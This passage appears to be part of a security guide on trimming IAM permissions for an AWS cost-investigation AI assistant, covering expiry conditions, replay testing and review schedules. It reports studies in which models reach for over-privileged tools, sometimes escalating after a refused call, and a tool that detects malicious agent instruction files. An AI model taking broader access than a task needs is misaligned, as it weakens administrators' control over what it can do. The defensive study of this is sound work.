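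Recent use doesn't prove that the assistant still needs a permission. *CreepScope* (2026) separates permissions that an agent never required from those that remain after it has finished with them. If an administrator adds the export job's log group for one investigation, last-accessed data will make that permission look current for months. An expiry date in the policy statement avoids the problem:

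```json
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-09-12T00:00:00Z"}
}
```

The log can also include permissions that the assistant used but didn't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of them could do the job. Six of the models each used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was among the highest on infrastructure tasks, where it was 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Temporary errors made the problem worse, so a model whose call is refused may well try something broader next. A policy generated from the log would keep the broader permission because the model had used it.

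*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on eight models, adding a label to each tool showing how powerful it was. On Qwen3.5-397B, which improved most, the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the labels mostly delayed the switch to powerful tools, since the model often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. With both the labels and an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, Qwen completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but still used one in 39.3%. Any company that builds its own assistant can easily add labels, but the policy still has to block the calls that matter.

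A task may have more than one smallest policy. In the NAT gateway example, `ec2:DescribeRouteTables` and `ec2:DescribeVpcEndpoints` can each show that the private route is missing, and the log records whichever one the model used. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and notes that the MiniScope paper, which describes a system for calculating an agent's minimal permissions, doesn't discuss whether the result is unique. When either of two permissions would do, the reviewer should keep the one that exposes less.

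An administrator also has to decide whether a policy should list resources by full name or by a shared prefix. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) describes a tool that writes policies for serverless functions and replaces resource names with a shared prefix, so the policy still works when new files appear in the same folder. An administrator could do this for flow logs, but the policy would then also cover any log group that a colleague later gives a name starting with that prefix.

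### A permission needed twice a year

Suppose a company needs `cloudtrail:LookupEvents` to investigate about two cost spikes a year, which come at unpredictable times. A 90-day record would include an average of 2 × 90/365, or 0.49, spikes, so the chance that it includes none is e^−0.49, or about 61%. If it includes none, Access Analyzer would leave the action out of its draft policy. Over the 400 days that AWS's last-accessed data covers, the chance of no spikes falls to about 11%.

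AWS says that if a customer removes this action, FinOps Agent can still answer cost questions, write reports, make recommendations, and detect and analyse anomalies, but it can no longer link a cost spike to the CloudTrail records that show what changed. In the NAT gateway example, an engineer would have to find the deleted endpoint.

A company that uses the assistant only for monthly reports can remove the permission. One that wants it to explain spikes should keep the permission, even if the log shows it is rarely used, because the exposure is modest and the permission is most useful when people are in a hurry. If the assistant needs to read content only twice a year, such as to search an application's logs, an administrator can instead grant that access for a few days when an investigation calls for it.

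### Replaying past anomalies

A company can measure this trade by replaying past cost anomalies under the smaller policy and counting how many the assistant still solves. The method would work like this:

1. Collect perhaps 20 anomalies whose causes engineers have confirmed, and include the rare kinds on purpose.
2. Run each one several times under the current policy and under the smaller one, because the model may choose different calls each time.
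3. Have somebody who doesn't know which policy was in force compare each answer with the confirmed cause.
4. Restore permissions whose removal loses correct answers, unless the data they expose is too sensitive.

The company should count wrong answers separately from those in which the assistant says it lacks evidence. An engineer loses some time when the assistant says it couldn't check the change records, but a confident wrong answer may lead her to undo the wrong change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least-privilege systems should be judged by wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

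The replay is difficult because old evidence disappears. The change may have dropped out of CloudTrail's 90-day event history, and somebody has presumably repaired the route table. A company with its own assistant can save the cloud's responses during real investigations and feed them back to the assistant later, refusing any call that the smaller policy wouldn't allow. FinOps Agent customers can't do this, but they could recreate the fault in a test account by deleting an endpoint and sending traffic through a NAT gateway, then ask a second agent with the smaller role to explain the charge.

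*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction files for coding agents by removing one requested permission at a time and running the task again. If the agent's code still passed the same tests, the tool marked the permission as unnecessary and the file as suspicious. It caught all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Each file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. This check is harder to apply to a cost assistant, because somebody has to judge whether its explanation of a bill is right, whereas code tests give a clear pass or fail.

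Testing permissions by removing them one at a time can also be misleading. The assistant could still solve the NAT gateway case if it lost either of the two calls that reveal the missing route, but not if it lost both. The company should therefore test the final policy as a whole.

Even with a perfect score on 20 cases, the smaller policy could fail on up to about 14% of future anomalies, at the 95% confidence level. This assumes the cases are typical of those anomalies.

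### Research on automatic permission selection

Software could choose permissions for each task instead of trimming one role. This is appealing because a permission set large enough for everything a general-purpose agent does will often exceed what any one task requires, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how well two models choose permissions from a written task description. The test used 100 tasks at an invented company with 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 similar tasks and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 six examples.

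| Result | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks without at least one necessary permission | 21% | 11% |

Department-wide limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure that would exist if every agent had every permission. Adding a model that chose permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%. But these figures also count necessary permissions that the system wrongly removed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, but no tested setting met both criteria.

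Cost investigations would probably be harder. The necessary calls are much harder to predict from a question like "Why did network charges rise?" than from a typical office task, and AWS has thousands of actions instead of 15.

Making the model stricter or more generous may not solve the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that leading models tested on the AuthBench benchmark can withhold access a task requires while granting access it doesn't. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports the same pattern from a study of how models infer permissions, and adds that some of the unnecessary grants were sensitive.

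Software can also try to predict what a user would approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, but 66.9% for users with no permission history. It also found that people still grant agents too much access, so a system that predicted their choices perfectly would grant too much as well.

For now, such a model is better at drafting a policy than at deciding on one. It could draft the session policy for each question, and a person could approve any request for more access, as in Progent.

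### When to review access

AWS advises customers to review DevOps Agent's permissions periodically but doesn't suggest an interval. A reasonable schedule for a cost assistant would be:

| Interval | What to review |
|---|---|
| Weekly, by an automatic job | Refused calls, new actions, unfamiliar regions and new versions of managed policies |
| Monthly | Calls by requester, a sample checked against the journal, and the list of automations |
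| Quarterly | Last-accessed data, temporary grants and trust policies, followed by a replay before removing anything important |
| Yearly | Rarely used permissions, permission limits and whether the company still needs the assistant |

Some events shouldn't wait for the next date:

- The vendor gives the assistant new tools, changes the limits on its access or moves it to a different model.
- The company connects another account, messaging channel or MCP server.
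- Somebody widens the role during an urgent investigation.
- A person who created automations changes jobs or leaves.
- A call appears under the agent role that nobody can match to the journal.
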